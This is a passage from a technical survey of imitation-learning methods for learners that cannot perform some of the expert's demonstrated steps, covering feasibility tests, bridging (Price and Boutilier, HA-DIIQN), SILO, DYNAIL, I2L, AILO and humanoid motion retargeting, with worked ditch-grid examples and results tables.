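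Suppose the learner in the ditch example has so far only walked from (0,0) to (1,0) and waited there. As a stand-in for the reconstruction error, we can use the squared distance between a demonstrated step and the most similar step the learner has made, summed over the start and end cells. The impossible step from (1,0) to (2,0) has an error of 1, because it ends one cell away from where waiting at (1,0) ends. The detour's step from (1,0) up to (1,1) has an error of 1 for the same reason, so no threshold can separate the two steps.

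The growing threshold helps here because it eventually admits both steps, so the learner has a reason to try each. The move up succeeds, and its error falls to 0. The error of the detour's next step, from (1,1) to (1,2), falls from 5 to 2, so the threshold soon admits that step too. Trying the jump leaves the learner at the edge, and the jump's error stays at 1. The learner can progress along a demonstration in this way if each new step resembles one it has already mastered.

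But the threshold rises on a schedule, whether or not the learner has tried anything. The detour's step from (3,2) to (3,1) starts with an error of 13. If the threshold reaches that level before the learner gets far along the detour, the impossible jump will already have had a high weight for a long time. If the threshold rises too slowly, the feasible steps stay excluded. Because the thresholds are percentiles of the demonstrations' errors, they admit some steps even when every demonstration is infeasible. The schedule therefore reduces the risk of permanently excluding an untried step, but it doesn't test whether the step is possible.

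A small positive weight may keep an untried step attractive. If a step makes up 6% of the expert's data and 0.01% of the learner's, the optimal discriminator gives it a reward of 2.6 even at a weight of 0.02. At a weight of 0, the expert's data provide no reward for it. An engineer could therefore set a minimum weight, but infeasible steps would also keep some of their reward, and a real discriminator may barely respond to such a small weight.

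Research on related problems offers more direct ways to find out. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a policy to stay safe under many conditions, some of which may make safety impossible. It keeps sampling conditions that it currently classes as infeasible, so that it can reclassify them if the policy improves. Past progress cannot distinguish between tasks on which the learner has never succeeded, so *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) asks a language model which easier skills would show that the learner is ready for a task. It then raises the task's feasibility estimate as those skills improve.

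The equivalent for imitation is to record attempts as well as successes. In a simulator, an engineer can place the learner in a demonstrated state it can reach, reward it only for getting to the next demonstrated state, and count how often it tries. A step that still fails after thousands of varied attempts is probably infeasible, but if the robot has never tried a step, a low weight on it is not evidence of whether the step is feasible.

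## Skipping or going around impossible steps

If every demonstration in the ditch example is a jump, the methods described so far give the learner no useful guidance at the edge. But the demonstrations' endpoint, (3,0), is still useful because the learner can walk there from the edge in six moves. Some methods therefore keep an infeasible demonstration and look for a later state where the learner can rejoin it.

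### Testing whether any action matches the expert's step

The idea is more than twenty years old. Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, consider a learner that does ordinary reinforcement learning and also watches an expert. It knows its own reward function and sees the expert's states but not its actions. For each state it estimates a value V(s), the discounted reward it expects to collect from there on. Normally this estimate depends only on the best of the learner's own actions. Price and Boutilier add the expert's observed behaviour as one more option:

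V(s) = R(s) + γ max { maxₐ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), Σ p_E(s′ | s) V(s′) },

where the sums run over next states s′ and p_E(s′ | s) is the share of the expert's steps from s that led to s′. The extra term helps early in training, when the learner has barely tried its own actions but has already watched the expert reach the goal several times.

The extra term is valid only if the learner has an action with the same effect as the expert's. Suppose that reaching the goal in the ditch example earns a reward of 1, nothing else earns a reward, and γ is 0.9. The expert gets from (1,0) to the goal in two steps, so the learner gives (1,0) a value of 0.81. At (1,1), the first cell of the detour, going back to the edge seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, while finishing the detour is worth 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so even a learner that knew the whole detour would turn back. Price and Boutilier observed this kind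 of lock-up in their experiments.

Their remedy is a statistical test. For each of its own actions a and each possible next state s′, the learner computes

z = |p_L(s′ | s, a) − p_E(s′ | s)| / √[(n_L σ_L² + n_E σ_E²) / (n_L + n_E)],

where p_L is its estimate of its own transition probability, n_L and n_E are the numbers of observations, and σ_L² and σ_E² are the variances of the two estimates. An action fails if z exceeds a critical value for any next state. If every action fails, the learner treats the expert's step as infeasible.

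Suppose the expert moved from s to s′ in 18 of 20 observed steps, and the learner's closest action did so in 3 of 20. The proportions differ by 0.75, and z is about 10.4. Price and Boutilier take the critical value from Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. At a significance level of 1%, this critical value is 10, compared with 2.6 for a normal distribution. They also divide the significance level by the number of next states, because making many comparisons increases the chance of a false alarm. The test is therefore slow to reject a step. Until the learner has enough data, it assumes that the step is feasible and overvalues the state, so it returns there and collects more data.

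This test requires the probabilities to match, so it is stricter than the first section's definition of feasibility, which for random dynamics requires only that the learner have some chance of making the step. The slow robot that advances with probability 1/3 would fail the test in every cell of the maze, although it can follow the whole route.

### Searching for a bridge

Once the test rejects a step, the learner stops using the expert's behaviour to estimate that state's value. If the learner has already found the detour, the value of (1,0) falls from 0.81 to 0.9⁶ = 0.53, which is still high enough to guide it toward the goal. If it hasn't, the value drops to almost zero, and so do the values of the cells leading up to the edge. Those values then no longer encourage the learner to explore the area where it needs to find a detour.

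Price and Boutilier use the term "bridge" for a short sequence of actions that gets past the infeasible step. They find bridges with a procedure called k-step repair.

1. The learner searches its own model of the dynamics for a sequence of at most k actions that leads, with high enough probability, to a later state on the expert's path.
2. If it finds one, it can safely stop using the expert's step, because its own actions now connect the state to the valuable region beyond.
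3. If it finds none, it keeps the inflated value for the time being. Whenever the value draws it back, it sets off on a random walk of k² steps, which takes it about k steps away on average.
4. After n unsuccessful walks, it marks the state as irreparable and discards the expert's step.

They tested both parts on small grids. In one, the expert moved in the four compass directions, while the learner could move only north, south, north-east and south-west. To copy a step east, the learner had to go north-east and then south. With the feasibility test, it reached its best possible performance much sooner than a learner without an expert. Without the test, it kept getting stuck and in the long run did worse than the learner without an expert.

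On that open grid, the learner usually found a bridge by chance before the test cut off the expert's influence. Price and Boutilier therefore built a harder case with a river three cells wide, where each step in the water brought a penalty of 0.2 and the goal gave a reward of 1. The learner could not copy the expert's step into the river. Without repair, it soon learned to avoid the water and never got across. With repair and k set to 3, it kept taking penalties in the river until it found a bridge, then quickly learned the best route. A learner without an expert found the goal only once in ten runs.

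Such a search may be too dangerous for a robot, because the random walks start where the learner has just failed, which in the ditch example is the edge of the ditch.

How well imitation works also depends on how the differences between the agents are distributed. Price and Boutilier define a measure called fracture, the average distance from a state where the two agents' best actions differ to the nearest state where they agree. In four mazes with fractures from 0.5 to 6, the learner needed more exploration to find the best route when fracture was higher. Many isolated differences can therefore be easier to handle than one large region where the expert's example never applies.

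### Bridges for neural networks

Price and Boutilier's method keeps a table of counts for every state, so it suits small grids but not camera images or joint angles. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) replaces the table with a neural network. Its method, HA-DIIQN, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The learner stores its own steps in a replay memory and trains the network on samples from it.

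To detect infeasible steps, HA-DIIQN matches each expert step to the most similar step the learner has taken, assumes that the expert used the same action, and records the remaining distance as an error. If the error is above a threshold, it treats the expert's step as infeasible.

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis acknowledge that a high error may only mean that the learner has not tried the step yet. EF-GAIfO has the same problem, but the mistake does less harm here because the learner can still look for a bridge around a wrongly labelled step, and the label changes once the error falls. An impossible step can also be mistaken for a possible one if an engineer sets the threshold as a percentage of the largest possible distance. In a 30-by-30 maze, missing a state by one cell is then an error of only about 2%, which may fall below the threshold.

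To find a bridge, the method searches the replay memory for a sequence of up to k steps that starts near the expert's state and ends near one of the expert's next n states. It can join two recorded sequences where they pass through similar states. For each bridge, it stores the first action a_b, the state s_b that action led to, and the bridge's length. It replaces a stored bridge only with a shorter one.

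The training loss combines two terms, L = λ L_E + (1 − λ) L_L. The second is the usual DQN loss on the learner's own step. The first has the same form but uses the start of the bridge:

L_E = [r + γ Q(s_b, a*) − Q(s_E, a_b)]²,

where s_E is the expert's state and a* is the action the network prefers in s_b. The weight λ is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One rises with the network's preference for a_b over the action the learner actually took. The other is log(1 + c) / log(1 + c_max), where c counts how often the network has trained on states near s_E, up to a limit c_max. If the network rates both actions equally, the first number is 0.5. After 1,000 training updates with a limit of 50,000, the second is 0.64, so λ is 0.32.

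This loss makes the network learn more about the bridge's first action without rewarding the learner for following the bridge. The learner adopts that action only if the task reward makes it worthwhile. As Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write the formula, r is the reward from the learner's own step, not the bridge's. That makes little difference in their mazes, where every step before the goal carries the same penalty, but it could distort what the network learns in a task with more varied rewards.

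The experiments compared HA-DIIQN with two baselines in two mazes, with ten runs per method. The baselines were plain DQN, which ignores the expert, and DIIQN, which is HA-DIIQN without infeasibility detection or bridges.

| Environment | HA-DIIQN | DIIQN | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2D Maze: steps needed for optimal performance | 43,000 | 90,000 | 121,000 |
| Point Maze: final reward | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

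In the 2D Maze, the expert and the learner shared some actions. The paper's headline figure of 64% faster learning is the reduction from 121,000 steps to 43,000. The reduction is 52% compared with DIIQN, which also used the expert's data. In the Point Maze, the expert could apply force to a ball only along the axes, and the learner only along the diagonals. HA-DIIQN reached its final reward within 211,000 steps, while the other two needed about 300,000 to reach 0.83.

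The Point Maze gives the clearer evidence for bridges, because DIIQN gained nothing there from an expert it could not copy. In the 2D Maze, some of the gain might come from no longer training on infeasible steps as if they were feasible. Testing a version that detected such steps and dropped them would have settled this, but Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis did not do so. They also left out GAIfO and other imitation methods, expecting them to perform much like DIIQN. Both tasks are mazes, and the method works only with discrete actions.

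### An older problem than the paper suggests

Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis are wrong to write that research on implicit imitation, the approach Price and Boutilier founded, had not previously addressed differing action sets. They list identical abilities among the assumptions of the 2003 paper, but only its first half makes that assumption. The second half, which is the source of the word "bridge", deals with agents that have different actions and presents the feasibility test and k-step repair. Price and Boutilier had already proposed both techniques in *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* (2001).

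In *Reinforced Imitation in Heterogeneous Action Space*, Zolna and colleagues (2019) had also used neural networks on a version of this problem. They combined recordings of an expert's states with a sparse task reward for a learner that had different actions. HA-DIIQN adds a way to find and use bridges when there are too many states to list in a table.

### Letting the learner choose its next target

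Both bridging methods need a task reward. SILO, the method in *To Follow or not to Follow*, instead rewards the learner for reaching demonstrated states and lets it choose which ones to pursue. It trains two policies together. The high-level policy picks a target from the next five states in the demonstration, and the low-level policy acts until it reaches the target or runs out of time. If the target is reached, the high-level policy receives a reward of 1 and picks again from the states after it. Otherwise, it receives no reward and the episode ends.

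The high-level policy thus learns to avoid targets that the learner cannot reach, without an explicit feasibility test. The training also discourages it from skipping too much, because each skipped state is a missed chance for a reward of 1, and a small discount favours nearer targets. The low-level policy can take as many steps as it needs within the time limit, so this method doesn't penalise a slow learner for falling behind the expert, unlike the tracking scores described earlier.

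At first the low-level policy reaches none of its targets, so neither policy would have anything to learn from. SILO avoids this with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as if the state the learner ended up in had been the target. The low-level policy can then learn to reach many states before it ever reaches the one it was aiming for.

The experiments compared SILO with a learner that pursued every state in order and one that picked randomly from the next five. The table shows how often each learner reached the final demonstrated state and, in brackets, the share of demonstrated states it reached.

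| Task | In order | Random choice | SILO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a new obstacle | 0% (42%) | 13% (17%) | 70% (50%) |
| Pick and place with a shorter reach | 0% (68%) | 23% (57%) | 95% (81%) |
| Assemble furniture | 0% (30%) | 10% (20%) | 40% (41%) |
| Push a real block past an obstacle | not tested | 10% (20%) | 25% (50%) |

The simulated results come from 100 demonstrations that the learner had not seen in training, and they show a large advantage. The real robot, which had trained for 12 hours, was tested on only 20 demonstrations, so the difference is five successes against two.

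The share of demonstrated states a learner reaches is a poor guide to success. In the pick-and-place task, the learner that went through the states in order reached 68% of them but never finished the task. Early in the demonstration, the block is slightly above the table, and the learner matched that height by pressing down on the block until it popped up, instead of gripping it.

The window must be longer than the longest run of unreachable states. When the researchers shortened the robot's reach so that it had to skip between five and nine states, they widened the window from five states to ten, and training took only slightly longer. Errors in the measured state did more harm. With block positions estimated from camera images, SILO still worked in the pick-and-place task but failed at pushing, because the estimates near the obstacle were too inaccurate for the learner to reach its targets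 there.

### Ten jumps and no detour

In the ditch example, SILO's reward is enough to produce the detour when all ten demonstrations are jumps. The learner starts at (0,0) and can aim for the states (1,0), (2,0) and (3,0).

| Targets chosen | Reward, ignoring the discount | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| (2,0) | 0 | fails at the ditch |
| (1,0), then (2,0) | 1 | fails at the ditch |
| (3,0) | 1 | reaches the goal, possibly without visiting (1,0) |
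| (1,0), then (3,0) | 2 | reaches the goal by the detour |

The best choice is to go to the edge, skip the cell above the ditch and aim for (3,0). The shortest route from the edge to (3,0) is policy D's detour, described in the second section. Distribution matching ranked D below waiting at the edge on the two measures that were finite for both policies. Here waiting earns only 1, because there is no penalty for visiting the five cells outside the demonstration and the unreachable cell matters only if the learner aims for it.

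The bridging methods find the same route if they search far enough. The bridge from (1,0) to (3,0) takes six moves. Price and Boutilier used k = 3 in their river experiment, and HA-DIIQN used k = 4 in the Point Maze, so neither would find it with those settings. With k = 6, each of Price and Boutilier's random walks has 36 steps. By their rule of thumb for grids with diagonal neighbours, n > 8k − 4, the search would need at least 45 walks, or up to 1,620 steps, for a single ditch.

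None of these methods removes the need to explore. HA-DIIQN builds bridges only from steps in its replay memory, so it can't record a bridge to (3,0) until the learner has been there. In this example (3,0) is also the goal, so the bridge appears only after the learner has solved the task once without its help. Bridges are more useful when the demonstration continues well beyond the ditch, because the learner then gets credit for crossing long before it reaches the goal, and the remaining feasible steps can guide it.

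### Penalising steps with the wrong outcome

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamics Adapted Imitation Learning*, introduce their method, DYNAIL, with a picture of an obstacle that blocks the expert's route and a learner that goes around it. DYNAIL does not look for a place to rejoin the demonstration. It keeps the usual discriminator, which in this case needs the expert's actions as well as its states, and adds a second term to the reward:

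Δ(s, a, s′) = log p_E(s′ | s, a) − log p_L(s′ | s, a),

where p_E and p_L are now the expert's and the learner's dynamics. The term is negative when an action leads to a result that would have been less likely for the expert. If the result has a probability of 0.2 under the expert's dynamics and 0.8 under the learner's, Δ is −1.39.

DYNAIL estimates Δ without a model of either agent's dynamics. It trains one classifier to estimate, from (s, a, s′), the probability that a step came from the expert's data. A second makes the same estimate from (s, a) alone. Subtracting the second classifier's log-odds from the first's cancels the difference in how often the two agents choose that action in that state, which leaves the difference due to the dynamics.

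Suppose both agents have an action "right", which takes the expert across the ditch. When the learner tries it at the edge, it stays at (1,0), a result the expert could never get from the same action. In theory Δ is minus infinity, and in practice DYNAIL limits it to −5. This penalty discourages failed attempts to jump. Standing still and every step of the detour have the same results for both agents, so Δ is zero for all of them, and any preference for the detour over waiting must come from the discriminator.

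DYNAIL's theoretical guarantee assumes that anything the learner's dynamics allow is possible under the expert's, and the ditch also breaks this assumption. A learner with an ability the expert lacks would have the same problem, since DYNAIL would penalise it for using that ability.

In simulation, DYNAIL outperformed GAIfO and several other imitation methods on a four-legged robot with one or two crippled legs, and on robots with a broken joint or less grip. None of the experiments blocked the demonstrated path. The only one with an obstacle placed it behind a simulated HalfCheetah, which earned reward for running in either direction, while the demonstrations showed it running forwards. The learner outscored a policy that was trained on the true reward and tended to run backwards into the obstacle. This shows that demonstrations can steer a learner away from a poor strategy, but it is not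 evidence that DYNAIL finds a way around a blocked route.

### What counts as rejoining

Price and Boutilier's method and HA-DIIQN both require a task reward, which also limits the harm from a misleading demonstration. Such a demonstration mainly slows learning, because the learner can eventually discover the best policy from its reward if it explores enough. SILO needs no task reward, but someone still has to decide how close two states must be to count as the same. In its success rates, a task counts as complete when the learner reaches the last demonstrated state.

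SILO's tolerance was 2 centimetres in simulation. With a tolerance of two cells in the ditch example, SILO would count a learner standing at the edge as having reached (3,0), and the episode would end in apparent success. HA-DIIQN's splicing carries a similar risk. If states on opposite sides of a thin wall count as similar, the search can join two recorded paths through the wall and produce a bridge that the learner cannot follow.

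A skipped state may also be one the task requires. Suppose the expert grabs a key hanging above the ditch at (2,0), and the goal is a locked door at (3,0). If the state records only the agent's position, the learner can walk around the ditch and count as having rejoined the demonstration, even though it has no key. If the state also records whether the agent holds the key, the learner can't reach any later demonstrated state, so the search for a bridge correctly fails.

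SILO's best result depends on the same kind of judgement. In the pick-and-place demonstrations, the expert carries the block in a wide curve through a point at the side of the table, then to the target area. The learner's arm cannot reach that point, so it goes straight to a later state. This counts as a success in the experiment, which is reasonable if only the block's final position matters. But if the expert had gone to the side of the table to dip the block in paint, the learner would have skipped the painting and still had a 95% success rate. Engineers using these methods should therefore mark the states that the learner must not skip, or include the effects of those states in the recorded state.

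## Imitating a feasible substitute for the expert

I2L and AILO train the learner to imitate a substitute for the expert that acts under the learner's own dynamics, whereas bridging methods keep the expert's states as goals and look for a way between them. Both train the learner against a discriminator, as GAIL does, but the discriminator compares the learner with the substitute instead of the expert. During training, they also move the substitute as close to the expert as the learner's dynamics allow. Neither needs a task reward or a record of the expert's actions.

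The learner could have taken the substitute's steps, so the discriminator is less likely to separate the learner's data from the substitute's perfectly, which would stop it from giving an informative reward.

### A lower bound on the expert's score

Gangwani and Peng call their method indirect imitation learning, or I2L. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that makes the expert's behaviour likely. Let f(s, a) be a score for taking action a in state s, and suppose a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its total score. The best f then maximises the expert's average score minus log Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

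Calculating the expert's average score requires the expert's actions, which state-only demonstrations lack. Gangwani and Peng therefore use the average score of a substitute whose actions are known, and limit the error this causes. Here, ρ_E is the expert's state-action distribution and ρ_S is the substitute's.

1. Assume that f is smooth, so that its values at two state-action pairs x and y differ by at most L × d(x, y) for some constant L.
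2. Take any transport plan that turns ρ_S into ρ_E. For each bit of probability that the plan moves from x to y, f(x) − f(y) ≤ L × d(x, y).
3. Average over the whole plan. The substitute's average score exceeds the expert's by at most L times the average distance moved.
4. This holds for every plan, including the cheapest one, whose average distance is the Wasserstein distance W(ρ_E, ρ_S).

Rearranging gives the bound:

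E_expert[f] ≥ E_substitute[f] − L × W(ρ_E, ρ_S).

In the ditch example, let f be minus the city-block distance to the goal, so that L is 1. If the substitute is a learner waiting at the edge, its average score is −2.125 and the Wasserstein distance is 0.875, so the bound is −3. The expert's average score is −1.5, well above the bound.

Raising the right-hand side requires both updates that fit f to the substitute's behaviour and updates that move the substitute closer to the expert. The bound concerns how well f explains the expert, but it does not guarantee that a learner trained with f will perform the task well.

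### Keeping the learner's five best attempts

In I2L, the substitute is a buffer of five trajectories that the learner itself has produced. Each round of training has five steps.

1. Run the learner's current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train a Wasserstein critic g to give higher values to the expert's states than to those in the buffer.
3. Score each new trajectory by averaging g over its states, and rescore the buffer with the updated critic. If a new trajectory beats the worst one in the buffer, it takes its place.
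4. Train a discriminator to distinguish the buffer's state-action pairs from those of the current policy.
5. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning, using the discriminator's output as the reward.

The discriminator comes from AIRL, a variant of GAIL, and has the form D = e^f / (e^f + π(a | s)). With the reward log D − log(1 − D), the policy receives f(s, a) − log π(a | s) at each step. The second term favours random policies. Because the formula contains π(a | s), AIRL requires the action taken in every sample, which the buffer includes but the expert's recordings do not.

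The demonstration influences the learner only through the critic's ranking. At the start, the buffer holds the best of some nearly random attempts. It improves only when the policy happens to produce a better attempt, so I2L still depends on exploration.

### What the implementation leaves out

The critic takes only states as input, although the bound compares state-action pairs. Burnwal and colleagues' survey therefore places I2L among the methods that match state distributions. The ranking also omits the substitute's average score, E_substitute[f]. To maximise the full bound, I2L would have to favour trajectories with a high f as well as those close to the expert.

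Gangwani and Peng do not estimate L either. Without f in the ranking, L only rescales the distance and cannot change which trajectory ranks first. The algorithm therefore follows the form of the bound but does not maximise it.

They checked whether the theory describes what happens in training. The estimated Wasserstein distance between the buffer's states and the expert's generally fell, and so did the gap between the two sides of the bound. They needed an expert's actions to calculate that gap, so they trained new experts under the learner's dynamics. The measured gap is therefore for these new experts, not the one that gave the demonstration.

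### How far GAIL, GAIfO and I2L declined

The experiments used four simulated walking robots, one demonstration of 1,000 states and eight random seeds. For the learner, Gangwani and Peng halved gravity, doubled the robot's density or tripled the friction in its joints, one change at a time. They compared I2L with GAIfO and with a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes only single states as input.

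Doubling the density reduced state-only GAIL's score on HalfCheetah from 5,974 to 923 (85%) and I2L's from 5,240 to 3,975 (24%). Tripling the friction reduced state-only GAIL's score on Hopper from 2,130 to 810 and I2L's from 2,751 to 2,084.

| Robot | GAIfO, same dynamics | GAIfO, half gravity | GAIfO, double density | I2L, same dynamics | I2L, half gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,082 | 1,518 | −234 | 5,240 | 4,155 |
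| Walker2d | 3,122 | 2,995 | 378 | 4,107 | 3,547 |
| Hopper | 2,121 | 1,683 | 440 | 2,751 | 2,566 |
| Ant | 3,452 | 594 | 3,667 | 3,320 | 1,617 |

When gravity was halved, I2L had a higher return than GAIfO on all four robots. But I2L's return fell by half on Ant, and on Walker2d it fell by 14%, compared with 4% for GAIfO. Tripling friction cut GAIfO's return to 876 on Hopper and 380 on Ant, but raised it to 3,858 on Walker2d.

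GAIL and AIRL generally did worse than I2L even when given the expert's actions. Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness when they changed the density or body proportions of Ant and Swimmer. Of the methods they compared, GAIL seemed the most sensitive to these changes, while AIRL matched their own method on two of the altered Swimmers.

On HalfCheetah with half gravity, I2L worked well when its buffer held a single trajectory, and a buffer of 50 did not hurt much. This suggests that one good attempt can be enough of a substitute for the expert, at least when a robot has to repeat the same gait for the whole episode.

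### An advisor for each demonstrated state

I2L depends on the learner first producing a good trajectory. AILO, by Gangwani and colleagues, instead builds its substitute one step at a time. It trains an extra policy, the advisor, to pick the action that would bring the learner from a given demonstrated state as close as possible to the expert's next state.

On the five-by-five grid where only the expert can move diagonally, the learner cannot go from (0,0) to (1,1) in one step. Moving right or up leaves it one cell away from (1,1), and staying put leaves it two cells away. The advisor therefore recommends moving right or up, both of which are useful.

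If the dynamics were known and deterministic, an engineer could train the advisor by minimising the average distance between the two next states. Gangwani and colleagues wanted a method for unknown and possibly random dynamics, so they began with probabilities. Their exact objective is to maximise

average of log ρ_E(s, s̃),

where s is a demonstrated state, s̃ is the learner's next state after the advisor's action, and ρ_E(s, s̃) is the share of the expert's steps that go from s to s̃.

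The logarithm is a problem when the learner cannot make the expert's transitions. A transition that makes up 1% of the expert's steps contributes −4.6, and one that makes up a millionth contributes −13.8. A transition the expert never makes contributes minus infinity. On the grid this happens at every state, whatever the advisor recommends, though a single such state would be enough to make the average minus infinity. All advisors then have the same value, so training has no basis for favoring a good one over a bad one.

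### How support estimation repairs the objective

Gangwani and colleagues replace the logarithm with a smooth estimate of how close a transition is to the expert's support, which is the set of transitions the expert makes with a probability above zero. A transition just outside the support then scores better than one far outside it, even though the expert never made either.

They get this estimate from a technique called random expert distillation, or RED, which uses two neural networks. One has random weights that never change. The other trains to give the same outputs as the random network on the expert's transitions. The two networks should then agree near the expert's data and differ increasingly farther away. The score is

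r(s, s′) = exp(−λ × squared difference between the two outputs),

where λ is a positive constant. With λ at 1, a squared difference of 0 gives a score of 1, a difference of 0.5 gives 0.61 and a difference of 2 gives 0.14.

To test RED, Gangwani and colleagues trained it on 50 expert transitions from Walker2d and from HalfCheetah, then added random noise to the next states. The score was close to 1 without noise and fell gradually as noise increased. The advisor needs this gradual decline, but this test does not show that RED correctly ranks the learner's actual near misses.

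### Why the learner does not simply follow the advisor

The advisor's training covers only demonstrated states and only one step ahead. On the diagonal grid, its first recommendation takes the learner to a cell the expert never entered, where its advice is unreliable.

AILO therefore trains a separate learner by adversarial imitation. The learner tries to match the state-action distribution ρ_E(s) × π_A(a | s), which pairs each demonstrated state with the action the advisor's policy π_A takes there. It gets more reward for returning to demonstrated states than for wandering, so it learns what to do in the cells between them.

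The target is only partly feasible. The learner can take its actions, but its states still occur in the expert's proportions. On the grid, four of the learner's eight steps start in cells that the target does not contain. If the learner follows the advisor at the other four, its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target is 0.22, compared with 0.69 for any policy under GAIfO. AILO's discriminator can still distinguish the learner from its target, but unlike under GAIfO, some policies match the target better than others.

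Training an advisor directly would require placing the robot in each demonstrated state, which may be impossible outside a simulator. AILO avoids this by reusing the learner's experience and giving each step the weight

[ρ_E(s) / ρ_L(s)] × [π_A(a | s) / π_L(a | s)].

A step counts for more if the expert visits its state more often than the learner does, or if the advisor is more likely than the learner to choose its action. Suppose a state makes up 20% of the expert's data and 10% of the learner's, and the advisor chooses an action with probability 0.6 and the learner with probability 0.3. The step's weight is the product of the two ratios, 2 × 2 = 4. The first ratio comes from a classifier trained to distinguish the expert's states from the learner's, and the second comes from the advisor's and learner's policies.

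Reweighting cannot help in demonstrated states that the learner never enters, because there are no steps from those states to reweight. The advisor has to extrapolate there.

### What AILO achieved

The tests covered five robots with doubled mass ("heavy"), half gravity ("light") or doubled joint friction. The expert data had 50 transitions, or 1,000 for Humanoid. The table shows some of the average returns as a share of the expert's return under its own dynamics. VAIL is GAIL with an information bottleneck. The last column is for a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, under the learner's dynamics.

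| Robot | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, heavy | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| HalfCheetah, light | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Walker, heavy | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Walker, light | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Ant, heavy | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.65 | 1.04 |
| Ant, light | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.75 |
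| Humanoid, heavy | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Humanoid, more friction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

AILO has the highest mean over all 15 combinations, at 0.56, followed by I2L at 0.51, VAIL at 0.47 and GAIfO at 0.42. Gangwani and colleagues count AILO as best or joint best in seven cases, I2L in five, GAIfO in three and VAIL in one. They conclude that a single approach may not be enough for such varied problems. In a separate test on Walker, they increased the difference in mass or friction step by step, and AILO's return fell more gradually than GAIfO's.

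AILO and the other imitation methods made little progress on light Ant and heavy Humanoid, although the last column of the table shows that both robots were capable of much higher returns. A light Ant trained on the true reward, for example, reached 0.75. The imitation methods failed to find such behaviour within the time allowed.

The learner did better than the advisor alone in all nine comparisons. It scored 0.57 to the advisor's 0.19 on heavy HalfCheetah, and 0.67 to 0.53 on heavy Hopper, where the difference was smallest. Most of AILO's performance therefore depends on learning how to get back to the demonstrated states.

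These results also make I2L's earlier advantage look less secure. In the 2020 experiments with half gravity, I2L's return on HalfCheetah was nearly three times GAIfO's. In the 2022 experiments, GAIfO scored slightly higher, 0.52 to I2L's 0.48. The later GAIfO used a gradient penalty and the demonstrations were different, so the reason for the change is unclear. An engineer should still try a well-regularised GAIfO or VAIL before concluding that a substitute is necessary.

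### Adjusting the reference motion for a humanoid

Research on humanoid robots has developed another form of the same idea, which is to adjust human motions that the robot cannot perform until it can perform something similar. This keeps more of the data than filtering those motions out.

*ReActor* (Müller, Serifi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a human motion to suit a robot while training a policy to track it. A user first matches parts of the human body to parts of the robot. The method can then shift and rotate the target for each part, and raise or lower the whole motion, within fixed limits. As the policy learns to track these targets in a physics simulator, the method keeps adjusting them to reduce the remaining error.

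Calculating the best adjustment exactly would require knowing how a fully retrained policy would respond to it. Müller and colleagues simplify this by assuming that the robot's motion shifts by a fixed fraction α of any change in the target. Suppose the target for a hand is 10 centimetres out of reach and the method moves it 2 centimetres closer. If α is 0.25, the hand moves half a centimetre in the same direction, so the gap shrinks by 1.5 centimetres. Any α below 1 gives the same direction of adjustment, so the method does not require its value.

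They then trained new tracking policies on the adjusted motions and compared them with policies trained on the output of two existing retargeting methods. The table shows how often these policies completed a motion.

| Robot | GMR | OmniRetarget | ReActor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1, 1.27 m tall | 89.9% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| Lima, 0.84 m tall | 91.2% | 79.9% | 95.1% |

The adjusted motions are not always feasible, because during the adjustment the simulator can apply a force to the robot's body that no motor produces. This force allows a robot without hands to follow a handstand, for example. Müller and colleagues penalise the force, but a heavier penalty causes more failures on difficult motions. The policies in the table did not have this force, so their success rates are better evidence of feasibility than the quality of the adjusted motions.

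If a method can change the target motions and only has to reduce the tracking error, it could replace every motion with whatever the robot already does, and the error would be zero. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Level Motion Imitation for Humanoid Robots*, add a penalty to prevent this. They first train a network to compress each human motion into a short code and reconstruct it. Then they alternate between training the robot and changing the reconstructed motions, but penalise any change that would give a motion a different code. In simulations with 13 motions, this further improved the robot's policy.

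ReActor's fixed limits on the adjustments have a similar purpose. *OmniTrack* (2026) instead separates the two jobs, first converting all the motions into physically consistent ones in simulation, then training a general tracking policy under realistic sensing conditions.

### What counts as close in the ditch example

I2L and AILO give the learner a target it can at least approach, but that target doesn't necessarily lead it around the ditch. The figures below are calculated from the two methods' objectives, not taken from experiments.

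Suppose I2L's buffer contains five runs of the waiting policy W. The buffer's Wasserstein distance from the expert is 0.875. Replacing these runs one at a time with detours raises the distance to 0.90, 0.925, 0.95, 1.075 and finally 1.25. A buffer that minimises the distance therefore keeps the waiting runs, and the learner imitates them.

The algorithm is a little less predictable, because it ranks runs by the critic's average rather than by their distance from the expert. When the buffer holds only waiting runs, an optimal critic with a value of 0 at the edge gives a waiting run an average of 0.125. The detour's average could be anywhere from 0 to 2, because the data don't fix the critic's values at five of the detour's cells, so the detour could enter the buffer if the learner found it. But once detours filled the buffer, any optimal critic would score a waiting run at least 0.875 higher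 than a detour, so waiting runs would return.

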